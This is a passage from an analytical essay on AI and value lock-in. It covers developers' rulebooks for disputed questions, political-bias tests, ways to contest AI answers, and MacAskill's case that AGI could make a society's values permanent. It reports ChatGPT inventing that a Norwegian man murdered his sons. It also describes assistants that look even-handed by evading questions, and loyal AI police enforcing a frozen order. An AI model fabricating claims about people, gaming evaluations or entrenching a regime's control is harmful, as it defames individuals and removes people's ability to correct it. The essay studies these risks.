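The experiment can't show which of the two readings is right because its questions had no agreed right answers. Researchers could repeat the procedure with questions that do have them, give one member of each group the evidence for the correct but unpopular answer, and count how often the group adopts it. They could also bring back a group that has reached agreement, give it a strong new argument against its statement, and compare how much its views shift with how much the views of a group that never used the system do. If the first group's views shifted less, reaching agreement through the system would have made it less willing to change.

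## What developers tell assistants to do with unsettled questions

The Habermas Machine looked for a statement that a whole group would accept, but ordinary assistants usually answer one person at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for how their models should answer questions on which people disagree. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which covers the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic's are in a constitution for Claude. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, and both admit that the models sometimes don't.

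### Two rulebooks

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Each rule has one of five levels, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) explains. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root rule, and only OpenAI can set a System rule. Companies that build on the model can change Developer rules. Users can switch off a User rule by asking explicitly, and a Guideline stops applying whenever the context makes clear that it should.

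According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), GPT should be objective on disputed questions unless someone asks for a particular perspective. It should not adopt one just because it thinks people want to hear it. This matters for lock-in because an assistant that guessed each user's politics and answered to match would never give users a reason to reconsider their views. But a company building on GPT can also ask for a perspective, normally in a system prompt that its users cannot see.

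The Spec also has a new principle that GPT should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". GPT can point out consequences a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI wants GPT to handle the Spec's own instructions the same way.

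A Root rule requires GPT to accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident, and to cooperate with authorised people who want to correct it, replace it or shut it down. If it disagrees with them, it should say so through legitimate channels.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's constitution relies more on character and less on rules. On political topics, Anthropic wants answers that help users "reach their own conclusions" and, following a principle in the constitution, trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and rigour. The company also repeats its instructions on neutrality in the system prompt of every conversation on Claude.ai. In the constitution, Anthropic predicts that parts of its current thinking will look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

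Each company can amend its own document at any time. OpenAI has published eight versions of the Spec since May 2024, about one every four months, with a public log of changes. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared the Spec with the views of over 1,000 people. Anthropic first published its principles in 2023 and revised them in January 2026, according to *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*. Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to promise that it will always consult Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and that it will say so publicly if it overrides either of them. Mowshowitz doesn't want changes to be as hard as amending the US Constitution.

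Rules that change every four months are not frozen, but because they are so easy to change, a new owner could rewrite them just as fast. If the rules are published, outsiders can at least compare the old wording with the new.

### How the companies test for bias

Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) set a goal of no political bias "in any direction" for ChatGPT. OpenAI's models were nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, according to a summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide. The biased answers mostly gave personal opinions, covered one side more fully or escalated the user's charged language. GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. Charged prompts presumably come mainly from people with strong views, so the models were least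 objective with the users who may have had the most to gain from objectivity.

Anthropic released its test of political even-handedness in November, while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. The test uses pairs of prompts that make a similar request from opposite political sides. Models are scored on how well they engage with opposing perspectives and how often they refuse to answer, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

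Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers, including Sonnet's own, and checked its grades by having GPT-5 grade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. So an assistant can look even-handed to some graders by politely avoiding the question. Where the two graders agreed, they may sometimes both have been wrong, because leading models often make the same errors.

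A more serious limitation is that a paired test can only compare the sides its designers thought of. Suppose someone had tested an assistant in Pennsylvania in 1738, using one prompt from Quakers who wanted no limits on buying slaves and another from Quakers who wanted members to be cautious about it. An assistant that treated both with equal care would have scored 100% without mentioning Benjamin Lay's view that slaveholding was a grave sin. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias.

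Some ways of training for neutrality could make beliefs more stable. In one character trait that Anthropic published with its test, Claude's role is to inform, not to "challenge existing beliefs". The company called this training experimental and said it regularly revises the traits. The trait would stop Claude from pushing its politics on people, but people sometimes need to be challenged when they are mistaken, and Mill thought they needed it even when they were right.

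Independent evidence is less favorable than the companies' scores. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant when popular models discussed contentious topics. The study, released in May 2025, doesn't contradict the companies' later scores, which were for newer models and measured something different. A model can help equally well with two opposing requests and still seem slanted to readers of both parties, for example because of its choice of words.

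### A closed answer and an open one

Treating two camps equally is not enough to keep a question open. An assistant could do more by:

- dating its answer
- separating the evidence from the number of people who believe something
- giving the best case for a minority view
- saying what would change the answer
- pointing to sources that the user can check

Take a patient who asks in 1985 what causes stomach ulcers. A closed answer might be:

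> Too much stomach acid causes ulcers, and stress can make them worse. Other causes have their supporters, but most specialists don't accept them.

This is an accurate report of what specialists thought, but it gives the patient nothing to follow up. An open answer might be:

> As of 1985, most specialists think too much acid causes ulcers. Drugs that reduce acid do heal them, but the ulcers often come back. In 1983 two Australian doctors reported in *The Lancet* that they had found curved bacteria in patients' stomachs. That doesn't prove the bacteria cause ulcers, because they might just live in damaged tissue. A 1954 study found no bacteria in 1,180 people, but its stain showed spiral bacteria poorly. If a trial found that antibiotics stop ulcers from returning, I would change this answer.

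Both answers begin with acid, so a patient who reads only the first sentence would learn the same thing from either. The open answer also tells the patient that the standard treatment often fails to last, which a count of specialists' opinions would not show. A researcher who read the open answer would know which trial to run, and anyone who read it in 1995 would see that it was ten years old.

The example benefits from hindsight. An assistant in 1985 would have had to treat other challenges to consensus the same way, and most of those were probably wrong.

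### What the rules would allow

OpenAI's rules support some of these behaviours. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). These changes are related because a model can mistake a true claim that is newer than its training for a false one. When Cook asked Claude about the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Claude replied that the problem was still open. It would have been correct to say that no counterexample was known when its training ended.

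Other rules could discourage an open answer. Under the October Spec, GPT should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, and some users would see two sentences about Australian bacteria as one. When there are several reasonable ways to do a task, GPT should briefly explain the trade-offs if it has reason to think the user wants to compare the options. If GPT applied the same test to beliefs, a patient who had never heard of the bacteria would give it no reason to think they wanted a comparison.

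OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that GPT can adapt to each user's preferences. This is sensible for tone and formatting, but if a user asks for short answers and GPT treats length as a matter of style, it may drop the minority view first.

Rules on persuasion affect whether people with minority views can get an assistant's help to spread them. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI let its models write persuasive political content for a general audience but prohibited content designed to manipulate the views of particular people or groups. It prohibited, for example, a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. Under this rule, an assistant could have helped John Woolman write an essay against slavery for all Quakers, but might have refused to help him write to those who owned slaves. OpenAI had good reason for caution, since propagandists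 could use a model to tailor arguments to a group's fears. But reformers also have to persuade particular people, and the rule's examples make it hard to tell honest persuasion from manipulation.

### Do open answers change what people do?

Hall and his co-authors also found that prompting a model to take a more neutral stance made more users trust it. This suggests that a company can present several sides without losing users. But users who trust an answer more are not necessarily more open-minded. They may be less likely to check it, so a balanced tone could lead fewer people to look at the sources.

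To measure this directly, researchers could randomly give people an open or a closed answer to the same question and count how many in each group open a source. A week later, they would show everyone a new finding that contradicts the answer and see which group changes its view more. If 4% of people open a source after a closed answer and 6% do after an open one, about 1,900 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could recruit that many from ChatGPT's users in minutes. Because adding a date takes four words while a minority case may take forty, OpenAI would learn the most by also testing each of the five behaviours separately.

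### False balance and other objections

The most common objection to open answers is that they create false balance on settled facts. A parent who asks whether childhood vaccines cause autism needs to hear that they don't, and an assistant that added a sympathetic case for the other side could do harm.

Even a developer who is good at telling settled questions from unsettled ones will make many mistakes if it tries to give open answers only to the unsettled ones. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 questions are unsettled, and the developer's system labels 90% of those and 5% of the 950 settled questions as disputed. It would then label 45 unsettled questions and about 48 settled ones as disputed, so more than half of the questions with that label would be settled.

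Some of the five behaviours avoid this problem because they are harmless even on settled questions. For example, an assistant can say which measurements would make astronomers doubt that the Earth goes round the Sun without supporting the alternative. It can also safely give dates and sources. Only presenting the minority case requires the assistant to judge whether the question is open, and it can reduce the damage from a wrong judgment by saying how strong the evidence for that case is.

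Another objection is that people want direct answers. Someone with stomach pain may not want to read about stains. The open answer above is about four times as long as the closed one, and an assistant that always answered at that length would probably annoy its users. Putting the direct answer first solves much of this problem. After that, one sentence on what would change the answer is probably the most useful addition for its length.

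The hardest objection to answer is that someone at the company still has to decide which minority views deserve a mention. An earlier version of the Model Spec called for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. By 1985 the bacterial theory of ulcers had appeared in *The Lancet*, a reliable source, but a developer could easily have decided that the view of two doctors in Perth was not significant.

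Published rules don't fully show where a company draws this line. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't show what GPT should do in difficult cases. The companies then have to settle those cases in training, where outsiders can't see the decisions.

A company's judgment is least reliable on questions about itself. In a critique of Claude's constitution, excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic will affect its answers to researchers investigating the company, or to users comparing Claude with its competitors. He still calls publishing the constitution a step in the right direction.

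Developers cannot avoid making these judgments, but they could make them easier to inspect. A company could publish a dated list of a few hundred questions, stating which ones its assistant treats as settled and what evidence would change that. Historians and doctors could then look for mistakes in their own fields. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September, so at least three large developers now have a document to which they could attach such a list. If companies compared their lists and found that they disagreed about a question, that would be a good reason to treat it as open.

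## Challenging an AI answer: legal complaints, Community Notes and Wikipedia

A published list of settled questions would do little good if nobody could get a wrong answer changed. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, tried to get one changed after he asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, though it gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly. He complained to OpenAI and got a template reply, according to noyb (2025). Noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, took his case to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. The case tests contestability, the practical ability to challenge an AI answer and have it reviewed and corrected.

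### What European law lets people correct

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Individuals can also demand a correction (ITPro, *ChatGPT needs ‘right to be forgotten’ tools to survive, Italian regulators demand*). The complaint suggests a fine and asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and train the model further until it gives accurate answers about Holmen.

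A language model has no entry for Holmen that someone could fix in seconds, as they could in an ordinary database. Its billions of parameters jointly determine each word, so an adjustment that fixes one answer may change others, or may fail when someone words the question differently. OpenAI had no faulty document to remove either. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that such inventions are new information, not copies of mistakes in the training text. Jansen also asks whether an invented statement about a real person always counts as personal data, a legal question that comes before any correction.

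noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that when a public figure complained about a wrong date of birth in 2024, OpenAI said it could block the output for certain prompts but could not correct it. In Holmen's case, the false answer stopped after OpenAI gave ChatGPT web search. Web search therefore fixed what users saw, but the model might still produce something similar without it.

The Irish Data Protection Commission now leads the case. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending and had recorded no progress since June 2025.

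The Irish regulator has closed at least one other complaint against OpenAI, from someone who wanted a copy of their personal data used in training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training text has no index by person, so it could search for an email address but not for everything about someone. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs, which would not help Holmen because the murders were never in the data. The person told OpenAI they were still dissatisfied, and OpenAI wrote back. The regulator then asked whether the person accepted the outcome, received no reply, and treated the complaint as resolved 18 months after it began.

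These rights are slow to enforce, but they at least exist for personal data. A historian who thinks ChatGPT misrepresents a massacre has no equivalent right, nor does a doctor who disputes its account of ulcers. The GDPR also doesn't cover the dead, which excludes most people in history.

The right to explanation in the EU's AI Act does not cover a chatbot's answer about the past, because such an answer is not a decision about anyone. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation uses a listed high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to make a decision about someone that has legal or similarly significant effects. That person can then ask what part the system played, but the right does not entitle them to a correction. The rules for the listed systems also start only on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's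 *AI Act* (2025). The research programme AlgoSoc warns that operators may avoid the duty to explain by arguing that their system falls under an exception.

### How Community Notes picks a note

On the social network X, volunteers can challenge a post on any subject through Community Notes. A contributor writes a short note with sources, and others rate it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A program then models the rating that user u gives note n as

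μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The last term, iₙ, is how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other terms. The program picks the values that best fit all the ratings. It isn't given any data on who is on the left or right, but Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the viewpoint factor lines up closely with politics.

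X shows a note publicly if iₙ is high enough, and the standard threshold in its published method is 0.4. Suppose 900 right-wing raters (fᵤ = 1) and 100 left-wing raters (fᵤ = −1) rate three notes. All the raters are equally generous, and the overall mean is 0.3.

| Note | Right's average | Left's average | Overall average | iₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular on one side | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
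| Popular on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Unpopular on both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | No |

The first note has the highest average and would have come first in a simple vote, but it fails because the raters' politics explain much of its support.

The real program also pulls every iₙ towards zero, so a note needs enough ratings to overcome this pull. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective minimum at ten ratings.

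### Accurate, but late and often unseen

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, cite a study that checked notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. They also cite evidence that attaching a note cuts reposts by 46%. The accuracy figure covers only one subject and doesn't measure how many correct notes never appeared.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 Community Notes on health and reports that 87.9% never gathered enough votes for a verdict. Raters are especially scarce in small languages. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.3 million, and X had published 149 of them. Yet X published Greek notes with 100 to 499 ratings more often than the global average (31% against 18%), so the notes themselves were probably not the reason so few were published.

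Notes that succeed also arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. Many users ask Grok whether a post is true, and its answer usually reaches them before a note does. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that, among queried posts that eventually displayed a note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first query, and only 5.7% of these posts had one beforehand.

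### AI joins the note writers

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting AI write notes while only humans rated them. X allowed the first AI writer to join that September. Miller and colleagues report that a year later, the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86%. Their Community Writer, which uses Grok models, produced 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026. For 42% of posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed one.

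Raters seem to think AI notes are good. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 written by people on the same posts. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank among raters closer to either political extreme, and more steeply on the right. But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones, probably because the AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

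But human ratings have not kept up with the number of notes. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of notes submitted rose by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). The total number of ratings therefore rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

The Community Writer predicts what raters will accept. Its developers trained one of its models on notes that people had found helpful, and a filter rejects drafts that resemble notes that recently failed. Another program withdraws notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it makes the system a kind of consensus-anchored AI, since a correct note that most people would reject may never reach them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) points out that X removes deleted notes from its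 public data, so historians could not easily count such losses.

### What Wikipedia has that a chatbot lacks

If someone wrote on Wikipedia that Holmen had killed his sons, any reader could delete the sentence. Under Wikipedia's rules, editors should immediately remove damaging claims about living people if the claims lack a reliable source. The page's history would show which account added the sentence and when, and anyone could restore the earlier version.

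In less clear cases, editors argue about the wording on the article's talk page. If they can't agree, they can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion or invite the whole community to comment. Whoever closes a community discussion is supposed to weigh the arguments instead of counting votes. An elected Arbitration Committee handles the worst disputes, but it rules on editors' behaviour, not on article content.

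Chatbot users have no shared page to argue over, since two people who ask the same question may get different answers. A user can press a thumbs-down button, but can't see whether others made the same objection or what the company did about it.

Wikipedia's procedures favour people with time and patience, and its sourcing rules tie it to published opinion. Editors may not add their own research, and views held by a tiny minority generally get no space in articles on the wider subject. If Wikipedia had existed in 1985, its article on ulcers might have mentioned the bacterial theory, because *The Lancet* had published Warren and Marshall's report. In 1955 the article would probably have cited Palmer's study, which found no bacteria. But an editor who had read Freedberg and Barron could have noted on the talk page that Palmer used a poor stain, and the comment would still have been there when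 Warren saw the bacteria in 1979.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Both procedures correct individual claims, but AI companies have also asked the public about the rules behind their models' answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers wrote a constitution from the statements that had broad support across groups of like-minded voters. It overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half. A small model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The model remained an experiment, though Anthropic later used a principle on disability rights from the project for Claude 3.

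In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project, people from several countries ranked possible answers to questions whose answers depend on values. OpenAI drafted changes to its Model Spec where these rankings differed from what the Spec implied. It adopted some of the changes and postponed or rejected others.

In both projects, the public advised the company, which made the decisions. The projects can still show where the values of a small staff differ from the public's, which is useful if the concern is that developers will lock in their own values. They are much less useful for protecting rare views. If one person in 1,000 holds a view, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. Even if the sample includes it, a rule that keeps only widely supported statements would discard it.

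### A possible appeal process

Developers could combine parts of these systems into an appeal process for AI answers:

1. A user picks out a claim in an answer and submits a source against it. The company groups appeals about the same claim.
2. The company asks its model the question 100 times and publishes how often the claim appears.
3. Twenty raters, drawn at random from a large pool, read the claim, the source and a reply. A score like the one in Community Notes decides whether the answer should change.
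4. If it should, the company adds the correction to a collection that the model consults on that subject. It then repeats the 100 questions to see whether this worked, and includes the correction in later training.
5. A public page records the appeal, the ratings and any change, with dates. Anyone can reopen the case with new evidence.

The fourth step means that people don't have to wait for someone to repair the model's parameters. The last would give outsiders a record of changes, which AI answers now lack. Complaints like Holmen's would need a confidential version of this process, because a public page about his appeal would repeat the accusation.

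Selecting raters at random gives some protection against organised campaigns. If campaigners make up 5% of the pool, they will fill five or more of the 20 places in about 0.3% of cases. If raters chose their own cases, campaigners could fill all 20. Requiring support from raters with different viewpoints also helps, unless campaigners first build a false record of rating like their opponents. Small languages would remain exposed, because a few dozen campaigners could be a large share of the pool.

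Staffing is a bigger difficulty. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users appealed each week, there would be 120,000 appeals. If 20 raters spent two minutes each on every appeal, the work would take 80,000 hours a week, or 2,000 full-time staff. Grouping the appeals into 5,000 distinct claims would reduce that to about 83 people. AI will probably increase the number of appeals, since it makes complaints easy to write. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that this is already happening to the Irish regulator, which has asked people to keep their submissions short.

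X limits how many notes an AI writer can publish according to its success rate, which is the share of its notes that succeed minus the share that raters reject. A writer with a rate of 10% can publish 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% can publish 500. An appeal process could ration submissions in the same way, but this would penalise people who were right before others agreed with them. Marshall, for example, would have lost most of his appeals in the 1980s and soon run out of chances to submit more.

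The scoring would also work against him. It stops a majority on one side from outvoting the other, but it doesn't help when both sides share a mistake. In 1985 doctors across the political spectrum believed that acid caused ulcers, so a note saying that bacteria caused them would have been in the bottom row of the table above.

An appeal should therefore be able to either change the main answer or add an objection to the public page. Changing the answer would need broad agreement, but adding an objection would need only a check that the source exists and supports the claim it is cited for. Freedberg and Barron's point about the stain would have passed that check in 1955, whatever the raters thought about bacteria. The page would also end up with many bad objections, so the assistant should link to it and mention only the strongest objections in its answer.

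Benjamin Lay's objection to slavery would be harder to check, because it rested on a moral argument rather than a laboratory result. Raters could be asked only whether the page stated his argument fairly. Even slaveholders might have answered that question honestly, and other Quakers could then have read the argument without their overseers' permission.

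## Whether a freeze could become permanent

An appeal process for AI answers works only while somebody has the power to act on an appeal. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could permanently remove that power and cause value lock-in, the lasting dominance of one set of values. This is a much stronger claim than saying that AI might delay the next change in beliefs or values, like the past ones about ulcers and slavery, by a few decades.

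### The case for value lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass. People can shape it while it is hot, but it may later set in a beautiful or a deformed shape. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes this pattern as "early plasticity, later rigidity" and calls it contentious. The standard historical example is Confucianism. A Happier World's video on the book's argument recounts that Confucianism began as one of many philosophies in China during an age of war and intellectual experiment. The Han dynasty later made it the official doctrine, and it stayed influential for about two thousand years, though scholars reinterpreted it many times.

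MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, would make a value system's dominance last far longer because software doesn't age. Passages quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* describe how people could extend their values into the future by building AGI agents that share their goals, hard-coding the goals, or uploading their own minds. If one value system then took over the world, no competitor would be left to replace it.

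*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) concludes that it is technically feasible for institutions based on AGI to competently pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument depends on three premises, some more secure than others.

It is easiest to accept that a computer could store values exactly. The values would be part of an AI model's weights, which are just a long file of numbers. Suppose the file has a trillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in a year. If custodians keep five copies and reset every bit to the majority value once a year, an error gets through only when the same bit flips in at least three copies. The chance of that happening anywhere in the file is about

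10¹² × 10 × (10⁻⁹)³ = 10⁻¹⁴

a year, or one in 100 million over a million years. This assumes that nothing damages several copies at once, as a war or a software fault might.

The next premise is that AI systems would carry out the stored values faithfully. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill published by Forethought, describes how a ruling power might train an AGI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of the police and military robots. The AIs doing the daily work will change as they learn, so its custodians periodically reload the original AGI to check that the others still share its goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

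Perfect copying of an AGI doesn't help much here. The original would know nothing about events after its training, much as the talkie model named Herbert Hoover as president. Somebody would have to brief it on each new dispute, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence its verdict. Developers would also need to give the AGI the right goals to begin with, which they can't yet do reliably.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are too complex and too implicit to express as a mathematical function. This is a good objection to hard-coding them. But the same paper holds that language models have already learned people's implicit values from text. If so, custodians could preserve those values by storing a trained model, without writing them down. They would preserve the model's flaws too, and they couldn't fully inspect what they had stored.

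The last premise is that some institution becomes so powerful that no rival can remove it. This could be a world government, a dominant country or company, or an alliance. MacAskill adds that two rival powers could bind themselves indefinitely with a treaty that AIs on both sides enforce, if each could verify what the other's AIs were trained to do.

### How long a frozen order would last

If an order has the same chance h of reversal every year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. Even a small yearly chance therefore makes reversal likely over a long enough period.

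| Yearly chance of reversal | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Few orders in history have had a yearly risk of ending as low as 0.07%. The Roman Index lasted 407 years, so if its risk of abolition was constant, the best single estimate of that risk is 1 in 407, or about 0.25% a year. A similar institution would then have a 9% chance of lasting a millennium. Even this estimate is generous, because the Index is well known partly for having lasted so long. Estimates based on Confucianism have the same bias, because it outlived many doctrines that few people now remember.

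The risks from different causes also add together. Suppose an order could fall to a revolt, a foreign conquest, a reforming ruler, a sceptical generation or a disruptive invention, and each has a 0.2% chance of ending it in any year. The total risk is then about 1% a year. If the rulers eliminate four of the five causes, the order still has only a 14% chance of lasting a millennium. If the population never changed its mind, there would be no revolt or sceptical generation, but the order could still be conquered. Stable opinion is therefore not enough for hard lock-in, which requires removing nearly every cause of reversal.

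However, the risk of collapse may not stay constant. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to make itself secure for twenty more, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 5% chance of falling in each of these periods, it has a 70% chance of surviving the first seven, which cover 1,270 years. With a steady 5% risk per decade, the chance of lasting that long would be about 0.15%. If the risk started at 5% and also halved with each period, the government would have a 90% chance of never falling. So whether a government becomes permanent could be decided long before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

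### Removing the causes of change

MacAskill isn't reassured that nothing in history has been permanent so far, because a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. He expects technology to remove the main causes of change. The table lists these causes alongside reasons to doubt that it will.

| What has ended past orders | What might prevent it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die | Life extension, or AI copies of the ruler | People and nations change their values without dying |
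| New generations think differently | Control over the preferences of AIs, and perhaps of children | Those in control may want different things |
| Rebellion | Loyal AI police and soldiers | Developers can't yet guarantee an AI's loyalty |
| Foreign rivals | World domination, or unbreakable defences | Earlier advantages for defenders, such as castles, were temporary |
| New inventions | A point at which nothing major is left to invent | Nobody knows when it will come, if ever |
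| Mistakes and disasters | Much better forecasting | AI forecasters may share the rulers' blind spots |

To illustrate the first row, MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Khrushchev could not then have succeeded him, or later been removed himself. The economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, he says, yet it "consistently rots". But software rots mostly because everything around it changes, so a power that controlled its surroundings could slow the change in its own values. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against an order that still has rivals.

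Competition between AIs could also erode fixed values. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AIs able to edit their own values would be far more likely to lose out if they valued anything above fitness, meaning their own survival and spread. An AI devoted to an old constitution would be at a disadvantage against one that cared only about growing. But competition might still leave values closed to revision, by settling on a single set of "fit" values that nobody chose. Hanson accepts that this could happen in the long run, but guesses that values would converge much faster under a central power that regulated competition.

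A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, argues more simply that technology, economic growth and population change drive much of the change in values, so values will change more slowly once those slow down. This is plausible but incomplete, since Pennsylvania's Quakers turned against slavery with little influence from new technology.

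MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, measured as expected variance, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this drop to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgment, not the output of a model. Holden Karnofsky also thinks AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he concedes that his discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy".

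### From a soft freeze to a hard one

The cases of AI mediation in use today involve soft lock-in at most. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how a personal assistant could produce it. Each user's values move towards whatever suits current conditions, at a rate w. The assistant learns the user's values at a rate λ, so its picture of them is always slightly out of date, and it pulls the user back towards that picture with a strength α. If conditions change steadily, users end up behind them by

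(1 + α/λ) / w

steps of change. With the model's default learning rates, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, people without an assistant are 20 steps behind. An assistant with the default pull of 0.1 doubles this to 40, and one with a pull of 0.5 raises it to 120.

In the model, users' values still change as fast as conditions do, but after a delay. However, users decide how much to rely on the assistant by how well it agrees with them, regardless of how well either fits the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". After an extreme shock, users with a strong assistant stayed badly adapted and kept relying on it. In a version where society's norms depend on what users value, the norms also progressed more slowly, which the researchers call "double stagnation".

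These results come from equations, not observations of people. The model doesn't include new generations, and it treats whatever society is moving towards as an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that if a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that held its users to their old values might protect them.

A delay does lasting damage if someone makes an irreversible choice before it ends. The Quakers took 88 years to go from the Germantown protest of 1688 to their ban on slaveholding. If AI advice had doubled that time, the ban would have come in 1864. That would have been terrible for the people enslaved in the meantime, but the delay would still have ended. If someone had also set up a permanent, self-enforcing constitution in 1800, before the ban, the delay could have made slavery permanent.

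People may face several choices that could make a freeze permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a regime could secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones, and that a constitution for a world government could last for an extremely long time. The route most closely tied to reliance on AI could occur without a dictator, through many separate decisions. Once people can choose the preferences of the AIs they create, and possibly of their children, they may choose whatever morality prevails at the time. Each family or company would decide for itself, but if they had all been getting similar advice from AI, they could well make similar choices.

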